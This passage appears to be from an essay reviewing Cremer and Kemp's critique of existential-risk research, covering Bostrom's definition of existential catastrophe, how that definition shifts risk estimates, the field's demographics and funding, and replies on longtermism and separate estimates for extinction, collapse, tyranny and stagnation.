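Cremer and Kemp see a problem at an earlier step, when researchers choose what to measure. They argue that most work on existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs. One is that humans should be free to become something better than human, with far longer and happier lives. The others are total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that people should in some situations choose whatever is best for the very distant future. They describe this approach as an ideal type and accept that not every publication that draws on it supports every part, but they think the most widely read ones adopt much of it.

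Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but never made another major technological advance, that would count as an existential catastrophe under his definition, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. They expect most people to find this bizarre.

The definition of existential catastrophe can change which factors look good. Suppose that a worldwide agreement to halt research would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point and raise the chance of permanent stagnation by 2. The agreement would raise existential risk by 1 point if both outcomes count as existential catastrophes, but lower it by 1 point if only extinction counts. People who accept the same estimates could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and a reader who saw only their totals could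 not tell why.

Cremer and Kemp also object that the people making these choices are very unusual. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a leading transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. A handful of very rich donors have paid for much of the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration is a mild example, since staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, suggested many of the people representing the concerned side.

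They recommend that researchers study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be. They also want more surveys of what the public hopes for, and democratic deliberation about policy. Part of their worry is the practical risk that people who believe an astronomically valuable future is at stake might use that belief to justify dangerous emergency measures. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, which would have everyone wear a camera, shows that this worry is plausible, though he presents it as something to evaluate rather than a plan.

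Defenders of the field could reply that an unpopular moral view may be correct, as opposition to slavery was when it was unpopular. Cremer and Kemp agree that a view's popularity doesn't show whether it is true, but they reasonably warn that relying on a single unusual view is risky when nobody knows which view is right. Relying on majority opinion carries the same risk. Future people, animals and digital minds can't take part in a survey or a citizens' assembly, so a democratic process could neglect them just as an elite one could.

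A stronger reply is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't need the techno-utopian approach. Everyone alive today would die, and people of nearly every moral outlook want to prevent that. Ord also appeals to duties to past and future generations. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views give reasons to worry about extinction, but deny that those views support strong longtermism. They seem to be right, because someone who cares mainly about people now alive has good reason to prevent nuclear war but much less reason to worry about whether humanity will settle other galaxies.

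Researchers probably can't keep values out of the subject altogether. A researcher who studies only extinction has already chosen to leave permanent tyranny to others. But researchers can give separate estimates for extinction, collapse, tyranny and stagnation, and let readers decide how bad each one is. This could matter a lot, because in the adversarial collaboration, the same 22 people's estimates differed by a factor of more than 100 under one definition and deadline, but were within a third of each other under another.
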